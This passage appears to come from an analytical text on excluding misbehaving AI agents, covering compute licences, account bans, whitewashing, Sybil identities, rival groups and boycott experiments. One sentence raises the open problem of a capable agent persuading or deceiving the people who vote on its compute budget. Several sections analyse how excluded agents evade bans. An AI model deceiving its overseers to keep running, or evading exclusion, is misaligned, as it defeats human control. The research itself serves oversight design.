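Compute, the processing power an agent runs on, is a promising benefit to withhold because an agent can do nothing without it. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, describe it as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. They propose that an agent should run only while it holds a signed licence that names the model, its compute budget and an expiry date. The chip checks the licence without contacting anyone, and stops when the budget runs out or the licence expires. A designer can then exclude the agent by refusing to renew its licence.

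In their scheme, the people whom the agent affects decide on each renewal:

1. Verified individuals contribute a special currency either for or against the agent. The agent holds none of it.
2. The mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 each produce a score of 100, while one opponent who gives 36 produces a score of 36. Broad support can therefore outweigh one wealthy opponent.
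3. The agent receives a licence if support reaches a minimum and exceeds opposition by a set margin. The margin can be larger for a first licence than for a renewal.
4. More net support buys a larger budget, up to a safety limit that no amount of support can raise.

The deployer also posts a bond, which it forfeits if the agent causes verified harm. In return, the deployer's liability is limited to the bond as long as the agent stays within its licence. Chandra and colleagues want a halt to be a pause for review with due process, not an immediate shutdown, partly because deployers would otherwise resist the scheme.

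A compliant agent may lose a vote because it is unpopular, even if nobody has found that it broke a rule. Suppose the fishery's agents faced a 3% chance per period of losing their licences permanently for reasons unrelated to conduct. The deterrent from permanent exclusion would fall from 14.0 to about 11.1, since agents would have less reason to protect a place they might lose anyway. A designer who wants to deter a specific violation should probably tie renewal mainly to conduct.

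Hardware can confirm which model ran and how much compute it used, but determining whether it caused harm takes an auditor or something like a court. The scheme therefore suits agents with a definable group of affected people, reversible effects and outcomes that someone can check, such as an agent that allocates a city's electricity. Chandra and colleagues exclude personal assistants, general consumer chatbots and weapons. They present a mathematical model but no experiment, and they leave open the major problem that a capable agent could persuade or deceive the people who vote on its budget.

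Compute also allows partial exclusion, since a designer can halve an agent's compute budget and leave it running. In the fishery, however, even a permanent cut would have to remove at least 71% of what membership adds to the outside option. An agent that loses half its compute may also keep most of its earnings if it drops its least valuable tasks first, and it can still break the rule with the compute it has left.

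MINT Research (2026) describes a US bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security similar powers. The department could limit a system's computing power or access, suspend it, or require a return to an earlier version. A developer could file a petition within 48 hours, but this would not pause the order. That would allow a fast response in an emergency, but a mistaken order would take effect before anyone reviewed it. Disobeying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, so enforcing the exclusion would depend on a financial penalty.

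#### Accounts and data

Many agents run on a model that their deployer reaches through an account with a developer. If the developer closes the account, the agent stops working until the deployer finds another model. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reports banning 11.4 million accounts, held by users of all kinds, between January and June 2026. In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3%.

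The two percentages show that wrongful exclusions happen often enough for an appeal process to matter. Neither is a false-flag rate, since most banned users did not appeal and the figures leave out the number of compliant accounts. Users can also be banned for reasons other than harmful conduct, such as creating an account from an unsupported location, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

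A ban deters more when the next-best model is worse. If a deployer can switch to an equivalent model within a day, v and u are almost equal and the deployer loses little. It loses more if its agent relies on tools or records that exist only on the platform that banned it. Anthropic lets users of several consumer plans export their data after a ban, which is fairer to users banned by mistake but also reduces the loss for those banned correctly.

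Withholding data is a less effective form of exclusion when an agent needs the data only once. A designer cannot take back a map of the fishing grounds that the agent has already copied, but can withhold a daily survey of where the fish are. The agent's loss then grows as its old information goes out of date. Unlike withholding a fishing licence, withholding the survey frees nothing for other members to use, although they may gain from knowing something that a competitor does not.

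## What excluded actors can still reach

Permanent exclusion deters violations in the fishery only while members earn at least 5.7 more per period than outsiders. Members earn 12, so the threat fails if an excluded agent can earn more than 6.3. The agent may have a good alternative, still get part of the benefit, return under a new name or join other excluded agents.

### Good alternatives

Agents usually have different outside options. Suppose 70 of the fishery's 100 boats could earn 4 elsewhere and the other 30 could earn 8 by carrying freight. Permanent exclusion deters only the 70. To deter everyone, a place in the fishery must be worth at least 13.7 per period, and if the boats share a fixed total of 1,200, the designer can license only 87 of them.

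The designer can also try to close off the alternative. Suppose a boat can earn 9 per period at a second lake, which is open to any boat. If the managers of the two lakes enforce each other's exclusions, an excluded boat is back to earning 4. The second lake's managers would have to turn excluded boats away more than half the time for the threat of exclusion to work, and they need a reason to do so, since they may profit from admitting those boats.

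Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, call the set of activities covered by one reputation an "arena". A broad arena increases the penalty for misconduct because a bad reputation follows the offender into more activities. But it also links activities that people may want to keep separate, such as attending an alcoholics' support group and trading online. A wrongful flag also does more damage, since it would close both lakes to a compliant boat.

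### Benefits that leak

Leakage is the share of the benefit's extra value that an excluded actor still obtains. Access to the fishery adds 8 per period to the outside option of 4, so an agent with 25% leakage earns 4 + 2 = 6 while excluded. Permanent exclusion deters violations only if leakage is below about 29%. Suspensions must be longer as leakage rises, so wrongly flagged agents are also excluded for longer.

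| Leakage | Excluded agent's earnings per period | Shortest sufficient suspension | Compliant agent's time suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 11 periods | 18% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 14 periods | 22% |
| 20% | 5.6 | 20 periods | 29% |
| 25% | 6.0 | 27 periods | 35% |
| 30% | 6.4 | none | – |

Members cause some of the leakage. A licensed boat with spare quota could land an excluded boat's fish as its own, and the excluded boat would pay up to 8 per period for this. If audits caught these deals as often as they catch overfishing, the member would refuse, because the threat of exclusion would outweigh the payment (14.0 against 8). But the deals are harder to spot, and a member would gain from accepting 8 if the designer flagged fewer than about 15% of them.

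Information reaches excluded actors even more easily, because a member who sells it still has it. A member could sell a daily survey of where the fish are to three excluded boats for 5 each, and the total of 15 would outweigh a threat worth 14.0.

Some benefits cannot be withheld from excluded actors. If the quota lets the stock recover, fish will swim out of the licensed area, where excluded boats can catch them. The designer can compensate by making membership more valuable. With 50% leakage, a place must be worth 15.4, which limits the fleet to 77 boats. Withholding a benefit that excluded boats cannot get elsewhere, such as a berth in the harbour, may be a better option.

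### Returning under a new identity

In whitewashing, an actor abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. If a flagged agent can return in the next period, it loses only the cost of the new identity, c, so even a permanent ban has no effect when identities are free. A violation raises the agent's expected loss by 0.9 × 0.23 × c, so c must be at least about 48.3 to offset the gain of 10.

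The price of an identity also has an upper limit, because honest newcomers must buy one to join and another after a wrongful flag. If an identity cost more than 67.8, they would do better to stay outside. At 48.3, joining leaves an honest newcomer about 23 better off over its whole stay, compared with 67.8 under permanent exclusion with identities that nobody can replace.

#### Why newcomers pay

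Friedman and Resnick prove that when players can easily take new identities, some disadvantage to newcomers is unavoidable. Their model pairs players at random in each period. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who defect earn nothing. If only one defects, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1. Some players leave each period and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but nobody can tell a genuine newcomer from an old player with a new name.

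If names are permanent, players can trust newcomers and defect only against those who broke the rule in the previous period. An offender who can freely take a new name, however, can return as a trusted newcomer. Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating after any violation, but then one malicious player or one typing error would end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust convention is "paying your dues", in which established players sometimes defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway. A public random signal determines when the established players defect.

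Suppose a tenth of the players leave each period. A defector gains 1 today and has a 90% chance of still being in the game tomorrow, when it must start again as a newcomer. If dues apply, it then loses 2 when it meets an established player, who would otherwise have cooperated, and 1 when it meets another newcomer, whom it could otherwise have exploited. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71, multiplied by the chance that dues apply. Established players must therefore collect dues in about 58% of periods to deter defection.

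A genuine newcomer loses about 1.05 in its first period and later recovers half of that by collecting dues from others. Its net loss is about 0.53, out of the 10 it would have earned over an average stay of 10 periods. The loss is small in this model, but the newcomers who bear it have done nothing wrong.

Friedman and Resnick show that, in a large population where mistakes are rare but never disappear, no equilibrium can do much better than one that imposes dues on newcomers. Established players must on average be sufficiently better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again as newcomers. Dues create this gap efficiently because part of what newcomers lose goes to someone else, whereas nobody would receive what they lost if they had to begin with low-stakes dealings.

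People also seem to be wary of newcomers without any such calculation. In experiments reported in *Exploring the Evolved Concept of Newcomer* (Delton and Cimino, 2010), thinking of someone as a newcomer triggered responses directed against free riders.

#### Judging strangers by other strangers

File-sharing networks made whitewashing a practical problem, since users could download files, share nothing and change names for free. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, simulated a network where each service was worth 7 to the recipient and cost the provider 1. Players who never helped others changed their names after every transaction. The rest followed one of three policies towards strangers:

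- If they always helped strangers, cooperation collapsed, because whitewashing paid best and other players copied it.
- If they never helped strangers, cooperation survived when players shared their records. It failed when each player knew only about its own dealings, because nobody made the first move.
- An adaptive policy helped strangers with a probability equal to the number of services that recent strangers had provided, divided by the number they had consumed.

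Under the adaptive policy, each player kept a running ratio of the services strangers had provided to those they had consumed, based on about ten services. If strangers had recently provided five services and consumed five, the next stranger was certain to receive help. After one stranger took a service without providing any, the probability of helping the next fell to 5/6, or 83%, and after a second it fell to 70%. With shared records, this policy worked as well as refusing all strangers until turnover reached about 10% of the population per transaction.

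These results don't contradict Friedman and Resnick's theorem, which concerns whether any player could gain by switching to any other possible strategy. The simulated players could choose among only a few strategies and gradually learned which ones worked well. An adaptive policy also penalizes honest newcomers for the conduct of earlier newcomers, so a competitor could try to keep newcomers out by sending in a few that misbehave.

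Penalising all newcomers does more harm when members come and go quickly. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2006) found in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* that this penalty works in many scenarios, and that performance suffers significantly only when turnover is high. This is a concern for software agents because a deployer may start an agent for a single task and end it an hour later. A platform that treats each instance as a new member would have almost only newcomers.

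### One actor with many identities

An actor can also hold several identities at once, which is known as a Sybil attack. If the designer fills an empty place in the fishery by lottery and 20 honest boats apply, an excluded deployer that enters 20 invented boats has an even chance of getting back in. It could also use the extra identities to file false reports or vouch for itself.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), proved that a system without a central authority cannot prevent one actor from using several identities under realistic conditions. One defence is to make every applicant solve a computational puzzle, but an actor with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as 1,000 participants. If the system doesn't test all applicants simultaneously, an attacker can reuse the same computer to create as many identities as it likes.

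Requiring members to vouch for newcomers is no safer. If each newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, five colluding members can admit any number of fake ones. If members run their tests at different times, a single attacker with minimal resources can pass one group's tests under one name and the next group's under another. With 100 honest members and five vouching for each newcomer, it can obtain 20 identities.

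Reputation systems can partly resist fake praise. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) describes a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation score based only on the pattern of ratings is safe from Sybil attacks, in which one actor creates many fake identities. A score can be safe if each member calculates it from its own position in the network, counting praise only if it comes through someone who has already helped that member. This prevents fake identities from improving an actor's reputation, but an excluded actor can still return under a new identity.

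Sybil identities also distort the statistics that a designer might use to check whether a benefit is fairly shared. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, prove that many popular measures of inequality are vulnerable to this, including the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all shares are equal. If three deployers hold 80, 10 and 10 licences, the coefficient is about 0.47. If the largest splits its licences evenly among eight invented deployers, so that all ten listed deployers hold 10 each, the coefficient falls to zero.

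### Making identities costly

The designer can charge for each identity, demand a deposit, make newcomers wait or tie every agent to its deployer. Each remedy can deter violations in the fishery, but each burdens honest newcomers differently.

| Remedy | Smallest sufficient setting | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | 48.3 per identity | must stay at least 9 periods to recover the fee |
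| Entry deposit | 43.5, forfeited as soon as the agent is flagged | about 5.2 per period, for as long as it stays |
| Waiting period | 11 periods without access | 11 periods at the outside option |
| Identity tied to a deployer | one per deployer, never replaced | must prove who it is |

An entry fee is the simplest mechanism because nobody has to judge anyone's conduct. An agent that abandons a name with a bad reputation automatically pays again to rejoin under a new one. However, a boat coming to fish for only five periods would stay away. Sharing the fees among members returns the money, but Friedman and Resnick warn that some would then stay only to collect their share.

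Fees also affect rich and poor differently. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. If a tenth of the players leave each period, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop the rich from cheating and re-entering. The poor would earn only about 10 over their whole stay, so none would join. A lower fee might still exclude some poor players without deterring the rich.

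A deposit is better than a fee for short stays because an agent gets its money back when it leaves in good standing. But a deposit doesn't help deployers who are short of cash. Someone must also decide when an agent forfeits it, which is why Friedman and Resnick prefer fees where participants distrust central authorities.

Probation, which gives newcomers reduced access, avoids upfront payments but barely deters newcomers from cheating. Suppose newcomers earn 6 per period instead of 12, and any flag restarts probation. Probation must then last 24 periods to deter an established member from cheating and starting again. If it lowered earnings by less than about 5.7 per period, even endless probation would not deter that member. But a newcomer flagged on its first day loses only one period of progress, worth about 0.3 units, so it has almost no reason to comply. The designer must therefore audit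 newcomers more often or physically prevent them from overfishing.

Newcomers could do useful work during probation. In the token system that Alechina and colleagues propose, they start with no tokens and can earn them by checking other agents' posts. If newcomers received free tokens, an agent could spend them without checking any posts, then leave and return under a new name for more.

#### Tying agents to deployers

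Tying an agent's identity to its deployer solves the problem of copied agents, because a ban then covers every agent the deployer runs. But the ban is only as hard to evade as the deployer's own identity is to replace. If the platform accepts any registered company and registering a new one costs 5 units, a banned deployer can return for 5 units.

Checking who is behind each company takes work. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification can in principle eliminate Sybil attacks, but someone must ensure that each participant gets only one certificate. In practice this requires a manual or in-person process, which can be expensive and slow. The certifier must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. A small deployer without the required documents may be unable to join, even though it would have followed the rule.

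Privacy is another objection. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* argues that a real name now works as an index to a vast, permanent collection of information about a person. A fisher who gave a real name just to get a quota would also be giving the designer a way to look up much of that information.

Friedman and Resnick offer a compromise in which an intermediary gives each participant one pseudonym per arena without learning what it is. They explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

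1. The participant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The intermediary checks that this person has not asked for a pseudonym before, then signs the envelope without opening it.
3. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet.
4. The participant opens the envelope and uses the signed pseudonym, which nobody can connect to their real name.

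A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does the same electronically. In the fishery, each deployer could have one such pseudonym, and a ban would be permanent without revealing who was banned. The intermediary could still guess which deployer owned a pseudonym by watching which one appeared soon after a request, but waiting a random time before using the pseudonym would make this harder. Deployers could also borrow other people's identities, although most people would probably be reluctant to lend them.

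### Identifiers for AI agents

Existing identifiers mostly show that two actions came from the same source. Commercial AI services ban accounts, but an account identifies a customer, who may run many agents through it. Anthropic's ban figures also count accounts, not people, so someone banned under several accounts would be counted several times.

Cryptographic keys can identify an individual agent. Only the holder of a private key can produce its signature, so a platform can recognise the same agent later. But a deployer can easily generate another key, so exclusion also requires making sure that two identities belong to different actors. Douceur pointed out in 2002 that most research on electronic identities had concentrated instead on making them persistent and impossible to forge.

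Several stronger schemes from 2026 remain proposals. Under the compute licences that Chandra and colleagues describe, a new name would be useless without a new licence. Under Arbel and colleagues' algorithmic corporation, an AI that started again would lose the assets held by its old corporation unless it could move them to a new one first. Törnberg's plan to hold operators accountable could build on existing company registers but would have the same loopholes.

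### Rival groups

Excluded actors can also create a substitute for the benefit they lost. Suppose excluded boats can open another fishing ground where each earns 10 per period, minus an equal share of 60 in fixed costs. With 10 boats, each nets 4, which is no better than their existing alternative. With 17, each nets about 6.5, and exclusion from the original fishery no longer deters anyone.

Compliant boats that the designer excludes by mistake can become members of a rival group. If the designer permanently excludes 2% of 100 compliant boats each period and replaces them, 18 boats will have been excluded after nine periods, even if nobody has broken the rule. With 11-period suspensions instead, about 18 compliant boats are out at any time. Reducing false flags therefore also makes it harder for a rival group to form.

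It takes fewer defectors to reproduce a benefit that is easy to copy. If the fixed costs were 10 instead of 60, three boats would be enough. Software is often easy to copy. Feldman, Lai and colleagues note that some commercial file-sharing programs enforced contributions by making their code hard to modify, but that a competing company could release a compatible program without the restrictions. Excluded deployers can similarly turn to AI models whose weights are public.

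Suppliers matter when the rival group needs something it can't make itself, such as fuel or computing power. A sole supplier may refuse to serve the rivals if the designer threatens to take the whole fleet's business elsewhere, but that threat is weak when the fleet has no other supplier. A sole supplier that sells to both sides can still charge the excluded boats most of what they gain, leaving them with little more than 4. Exclusion is easier to undermine when several suppliers compete for the rivals' business, because competition keeps prices low and the rivals can buy from another supplier if one boycotts them.

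Excluded boats may also keep fishing the same lake. Suppose each poaching boat earns 5 and reduces the 100 members' shared catch by 10. Fourteen poachers would lower each member's earnings to 10.6, only 5.6 more than a poacher earns, so exclusion would fail. The designer needs patrols or some other way to keep excluded boats off the water, because otherwise each exclusion makes the next one less effective.

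### When the benefit is a necessity

Exclusion deters most, and does the most harm, when the excluded actor has no alternative. Suppose a deployer has bought a boat on credit and would lose 20 per period without access to the fishery. Permanent exclusion would cost it about 271, four times the ordinary deployer's 67.8, so a wrongful flag could ruin it.

Such a severe penalty is unnecessary for this deployer, because a suspension of two periods is enough to deter a violation, whereas others need 11. If the designer knows how much each deployer depends on the fishery, it can give the more dependent ones shorter suspensions without weakening the rule. But deployers would have a reason to exaggerate their dependence, and those with better alternatives might object to longer suspensions for the same offence.

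A guaranteed minimum requires less information. Permanent exclusion still works if excluded agents earn up to 6.3, so the designer could raise the ordinary outside option from 4 to 6 for any deployer that would otherwise earn less than 6. This top-up is deliberate leakage, and exclusion will still work only if other leakage is small.

There is a good argument for withdrawing the fishing licence of a boat that repeatedly overfishes. The boat threatens everyone's living, and licences are scarce, so its place could go to a boat that needs one and would keep the rule. This doesn't justify complete exclusion, which would also withhold food and emergency help. The designer can usually provide those without giving the violator another chance to overfish.

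Excluding an agent may harm people who did not break the rule. A crew may depend on the catch of a fishing boat that an agent manages, and patients may depend on an agent that orders a clinic's medicines. In such cases, the designer can suspend the agent and let a person or another agent take over its essential work. The deployer still loses the profit from the agent's other work.

An exclusion has greater consequences when providers share it. Friedman and Resnick retell a newspaper report of a woman who invented illnesses in online support groups and joined another group each time one expelled her. A shared register could have stopped her, but it could also have shut a genuinely ill person out of every group after one false accusation. If a register covers something people cannot do without, a ban should probably not spread to other providers until someone independent has reviewed it.

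## Enforcing the rule without a central authority

In the mechanisms described so far, the designer audits agents and imposes sanctions. Some groups of agents have no platform or regulator, so members must punish or exclude violators themselves. Whether a member does so depends on what it would lose by enforcing the rule.

Suppose five fishers share the 100-ton lake and have agreed to catch 10 tons each. If one takes 20 tons, each of the others loses 4 tons over two months, or 16 tons in total. One fisher could prevent this by patrolling the lake, which takes time worth 6 tons of fish. The patrol is worthwhile for the group, but the fisher who patrols gives up 6 tons to save 4. Even if the patrol took time worth only 3 tons, each fisher would rather leave it to someone else, a problem called second-order free riding.

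Punishing a violation afterwards is even harder to justify. Suppose a fisher threatens to cut the nets of anyone who overfishes. Carrying out the threat would take effort worth 2 tons of fish and would not bring back the fish already taken, so a violator who expects the fisher to compare payoffs will ignore it. Punishment might still benefit the fisher if it prevented later violations, but members who punished no one would share that benefit. People in laboratory experiments often punish others even when they lose by doing so, but a designer cannot count on software to do the same.

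### Punishers and excluders in a group of five

Exclusion can avoid this problem because it may benefit the agent that carries it out. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) compares exclusion with fines in a public goods game. Each of five players either contributes 1 unit to a pool or free-rides by contributing nothing. The game triples the pool and divides it equally among all five players, so each contribution returns 0.6 to the player who made it, for a net loss of 0.4. Each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does.

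A punisher contributes and then pays to fine each free rider. Suppose one punisher meets four free riders, and each fine costs it 0.03 to impose. It gets back 0.6 of its contribution of 1 and spends 0.12 on imposing fines, so it earns 0.6 − 1 − 0.12 = −0.52. It would lose 0.4 even if imposing fines were free. The four free riders may also do badly, but in a large population almost all free riders never meet the punisher, and they earn 0. Players in the model tend to copy more successful players, so punishment dies out however large the fine is.

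An excluder contributes and then pays a cost e to deny each free rider its share. Among four free riders, its payoff follows in three steps:

1. It contributes 1, which becomes 3.
2. It excludes the other four players and keeps the whole 3, so it has gained 2.
3. It pays for four exclusions, which leaves 2 − 4e.

The excluded players earn 0, so the excluder earns more than they do if the cost of each exclusion, e, is less than 0.5. At a cost of 0.03, it earns 1.88. In general, with n players, a contribution c and a multiplication factor r, the excluder earns more than the excluded players if e is less than c(r − 1) / (n − 1).

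#### Once enforcers are common

Punishers can do better than free riders if there are enough of them. When a fine of 0.5 costs 0.03 to impose, punishers must make up at least a quarter of a population in which everyone else is a free rider. Plain contributors, who pay into the pool but never punish anyone, are a larger problem because they earn as much as punishers when there are no free riders and more whenever one appears.

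Each new free rider makes punishment slightly less common. Free riders save 0.4 by not contributing, but each punisher among the four other players fines them 0.5. If fewer than 20% of players are punishers, the expected fines total less than 0.4, and free riding is again more profitable than contributing. In simulations with 10,000 players that started with only punishers, players who contributed but did not punish gradually replaced them, and free riders then took over.

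Plain contributors also avoid the cost of exclusion, but they risk ending up in a group without an excluder. In a group with one free rider, an excluder pays 0.03 to remove it. A plain contributor earns 2 if at least one of the other three players is an excluder, but only 1.4 if none is, because the free rider then takes a share. Excluding is better if the chance that none of the three is an excluder is above 0.03 / 0.6, or 5%. This holds while excluders make up less than about 63% of the population, so their share recovers when it falls below that level.

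Far fewer excluders are enough to keep free riders out. A free rider among four contributors earns 2.4 if none of them is an excluder and nothing otherwise, while a contributor in a population without free riders earns 2. Free riding therefore earns more on average only if at least 83% of such groups contain no excluder, which requires excluders to make up less than about 4.5% of the population. Most of the population can therefore be plain contributors, and free riders will still be kept out without anyone punishing those contributors for failing to enforce.

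### What the excluder's advantage depends on

The lone excluder profits because its contribution still triples when nobody else shares the result. Fewer boats sharing a catch of fish each get more, but denying one boat a weather forecast gives the others nothing extra. If each contribution were worth 0.6 to every player with access, however many there were, the lone excluder would earn 0.6 − 1 − 0.12 = −0.52, the same as the punisher. Some projects fall between these cases because they produce less when fewer take part. At an exclusion cost of 0.03, the lone excluder gains only if its contribution is still multiplied by more than 1.12.

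Sasaki and Uchida acknowledge that their model covers only exclusion that benefits the excluder. They cite an experiment in which exclusion worked even though it lowered the excluders' payoffs in the short term.

Failed exclusions also matter a lot when excluders are rare. If each attempt succeeds half the time, a lone excluder keeps on average only about 39% of the tripled contribution, and excluding is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.04 per free rider, compared with 0.5 when exclusion always works. If fewer than about 41% of attempts succeed, the lone excluder loses even when exclusion costs nothing. The problem is smaller when a group has several excluders, because a free rider stays only if all of them fail. With four excluders and a 50% success rate, that happens one time in 16.

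The model's results for a 50% success rate are consistent with this. At a cost of 0.03, excluders could take over from free riders. They also replaced plain contributors in a simulation where they started as 10% of the population. At costs of 0.13 and 0.18, excluders could protect a population they already dominated but could not take over from free riders. At 0.28, free riders eventually displaced them.

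The excluder must also remove most of the free riders. If it removed only one of four, the remaining four players would get 0.75 each, and the excluder would lose at least 0.25. At a cost of 0.03 per free rider, it must remove at least three. Exclusion is harder to sustain in larger groups because there are more free riders to remove, while the return on one contribution stays the same. A lone excluder gains only if the cost per free rider is below about 0.67 in a group of 4, 0.22 in a group of 10 and 0.02 in a group of 100.

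#### When detection costs something

The most doubtful assumption for software agents is that detection uses no resources. If excluders must spend resources on monitoring even when there are no free riders, plain contributors earn more than excluders in a fully cooperative population. Excluders then become rarer, and free riders eventually return. Sasaki and Uchida suggest that members take turns monitoring, but someone must still notice when a member skips its turn.

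Monitoring may take little effort when agents work closely together. Sasaki and Uchida point to a field study of a coastal fishing group whose members shared profits and watched each other. Members who cheated could lose their place in profitable joint activities, such as searching for promising fishing spots.

In the larger fishery, an inspection costs 2 units. Suppose a boat inspects another and, if it finds a violation, has it suspended for 11 periods. In a fleet of 100 that shares a fixed catch, the inspecting boat would gain only about 0.75 units from the suspension, so it would lose by inspecting even if it were certain to find a violation. In a fleet of five sharing 60 units, it would gain about 18.5 units, so inspections would be worthwhile if more than 11% of them led to a suspension. However, a false report that led to a suspension would bring the same gain.

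### Individual enforcers and common funds

Members can also fund enforcement in advance by contributing to a common pool. Researchers call this pool punishment or pool exclusion, and they call enforcement by individuals peer punishment or peer exclusion. A pool enforcer contributes in every round, whereas a peer enforcer spends resources only when it meets a free rider.

In *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017) made these strategies compete directly. They used the same group size, multiplication factor and contribution as Sasaki and Uchida. A peer enforcer paid 0.4 for each free rider it sanctioned, a pool enforcer paid 0.4 per round, and each fine was also 0.4. Players could stay out of the game and earn 1. Occasionally, one of the 100 players compared its payoff with another's and tended to copy the more successful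 strategy. Very rarely, a player switched to a random strategy.

Liu and colleagues then repeated each contest with second-order sanctions, which also punish or exclude members who do not help enforce the rule. The table shows how common each enforcement strategy was in the long run when players always copied a more successful player. The rest were players who only contributed, free riders and players who stayed out.

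| Contest | Without second-order sanctions | With second-order sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Pool exclusion and pool punishment | exclusion 25%, punishment 6% | pool exclusion 100% |
| Peer exclusion and peer punishment | exclusion 59%, punishment 39% | peer exclusion 100% |
| Peer exclusion and pool exclusion | peer 97%, pool 0.3% | pool exclusion 100% |
| All four | peer exclusion 56%, peer punishment 42%, both pools under 1% | pool exclusion 100% |

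Exclusion did better than the matching form of punishment in every contest, partly because it can get started in a population of free riders. A lone pool excluder keeps all of its tripled contribution and earns 3 − 1 − 0.4 = 1.6, while a lone pool punisher shares its own and earns 0.6 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.8. But pool exclusion did not guarantee cooperation. When it competed with pool punishment without second-order sanctions, free riders and players who stayed out still made up 31% of the population on average.

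In the comparison, both sanctions cost the same to impose, but exclusion is more severe. A free rider among four contributors loses 2.4 when one of them excludes it and 0.4 when one of them fines it. Liu and colleagues therefore tried higher fines. Without second-order sanctions, exclusion kept its advantage even when the fine was more than eight times the cost of imposing it. With second-order sanctions, fines that severe pushed excluders' payoffs below zero, and punishers won.

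#### Why the ranking of peer and pool exclusion reverses

Without second-order sanctions, a pool excluder in a fully cooperative group earns 1.6 while a plain contributor earns 2. Plain contributors therefore replace pool excluders, which then allows free riders to spread. Peer excluders also earn 2 when there is nobody to exclude, so plain contributors have no payoff advantage over them.

Second-order exclusion reverses the ranking because pool excluders expel anyone who has not paid into the fund, including peer excluders, but peer excluders do not expel pool excluders. Payments into the fund are also visible before any violation occurs, whereas peer excluders look just like plain contributors until a free rider appears.

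The model also lets pool excluders profit from members they expel. Suppose one pool excluder joins four peer excluders. All five contribute, so the pool is worth 15. The newcomer expels the other four, keeps the whole pool and earns 15 − 1 − 0.4 = 13.6, compared with 2 in ordinary cooperation. The expelled members lose their contributions even though they followed the rule and were willing to enforce it. Pool exclusion therefore succeeds partly through confiscation, which a designer would probably have to prohibit before anyone agreed to join.

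Sasaki and Uchida found second-order exclusion less useful. In their preliminary simulations, ordinary excluders and plain contributors often displaced the agents that used it and then coexisted. Neither model includes wrongful exclusions, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

### Boycotts by learning agents

Agents in these models choose among a few fixed strategies. In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested whether agents that learn by trial and error could make breaking the rule unprofitable by boycotting violators, without a central authority or dedicated policing agents.

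Five agents gathered apples on a 20-by-20 grid under a rule to collect no more than 3 at a time. A tree died if agents took more than 5 apples from it, and a new one appeared elsewhere. The experimenters built four agents to follow the rule, while the fifth collected up to 5 apples at a time. A simple test of how much each agent collected identified the violator without error.

To implement the boycott, the experimenters set each compliant agent's training reward to the number of apples it collected minus a boycott ratio times the average number that flagged agents collected. At a ratio of 1, depriving a lone violator of an apple was worth as much as collecting one. Agents could learn to do this by taking apples that the violator would otherwise have reached. The experimenters trained the agents for 30,000 rounds of the game and averaged the results of 100 rounds.

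In a second experiment, the violator was also stronger. It could collect 5 apples in one step, while the others needed two steps. The rule required agents to train with a reward that discouraged greed. An agent that had collected more than 2 apples in the previous three steps received −1 instead of the usual reward. The strong agent ignored this rule. A neural network learned to recognise violators from their past rewards with high accuracy, which improved with longer records.

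| Boycott ratio | First experiment: violator | First experiment: compliant agents | Stronger violator | Compliant agents facing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no boycott) | 1063.3 | 976.0 | 1110.0 | 795.5 |
| 0.5 | 1013.9 | 963.8 | 1045.0 | 791.2 |
| 1.0 | 891.7 | 949.5 | 969.0 | 777.8 |
| 1.5 | 871.7 | 948.6 | 869.6 | 762.2 |
| 2.0 | 818.0 | 909.9 | 859.6 | 703.1 |
| Violator's return if it complied | 984.7 | – | 887.2 | – |

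In the first experiment, a boycott ratio of 1 was enough to make violating the rule less rewarding than complying. The violator's return fell from 1063.3 to 891.7 apples, below the 984.7 it would have earned by complying. Each compliant agent's return also fell, from 976.0 to 949.5 apples.

The stronger violator required a ratio of 1.5 for two reasons. It gained 222.8 apples by breaking the rule, compared with 78.6 in the first experiment. A ratio of 1 also reduced its return by less (141 apples instead of 171.6), probably because a faster agent can often reach an apple before the boycotters do.

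As boycotts grew heavier, the compliant agents lost more for each apple the violator lost. In the first experiment, when the ratio rose from 1 to 2, the violator lost another 73.7 apples and the four compliant agents together lost another 158.4.

Perfect detection also mattered. Suppose the boycott applied only in periods when an agent was flagged, and hurt wrongly flagged agents as much as correctly flagged ones. At a ratio of 1, the detection rate would have to exceed the false-flag rate by at least 78.6 / 171.6, or 46 percentage points. The audits in the running case achieve a gap of only 23 points. Sun and colleagues say the effect of detection errors is an open question.

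#### The payoffs before and after

A third experiment used ten agents. Eight always complied, while the experimenters trained the other two in every combination of complying and violating, first without a boycott and then with one at a ratio of 2. The two agents are interchangeable, so each row gives a complete payoff matrix.

| | Both comply | One violates: violator's return | One violates: other agent's return | Both violate |
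|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boycott | 728.1 each | 935.0 | 677.4 | 844.2 each |
| With the boycott | 728.1 each | 481.0 | 683.1 | 677.8 each |

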